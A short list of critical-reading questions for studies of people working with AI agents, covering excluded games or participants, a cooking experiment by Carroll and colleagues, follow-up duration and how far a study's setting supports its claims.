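- Which games or participants did they leave out, and did they set the rule beforehand? In Carroll and colleagues' cooking experiment, the lead over self-play just missed significance once the uncooperative games counted.
- How long did people work with the agent, and did anyone check again after a few weeks?
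- Was it a game, a simulator, a staged exercise or a workplace, and does the claim go any further than that?
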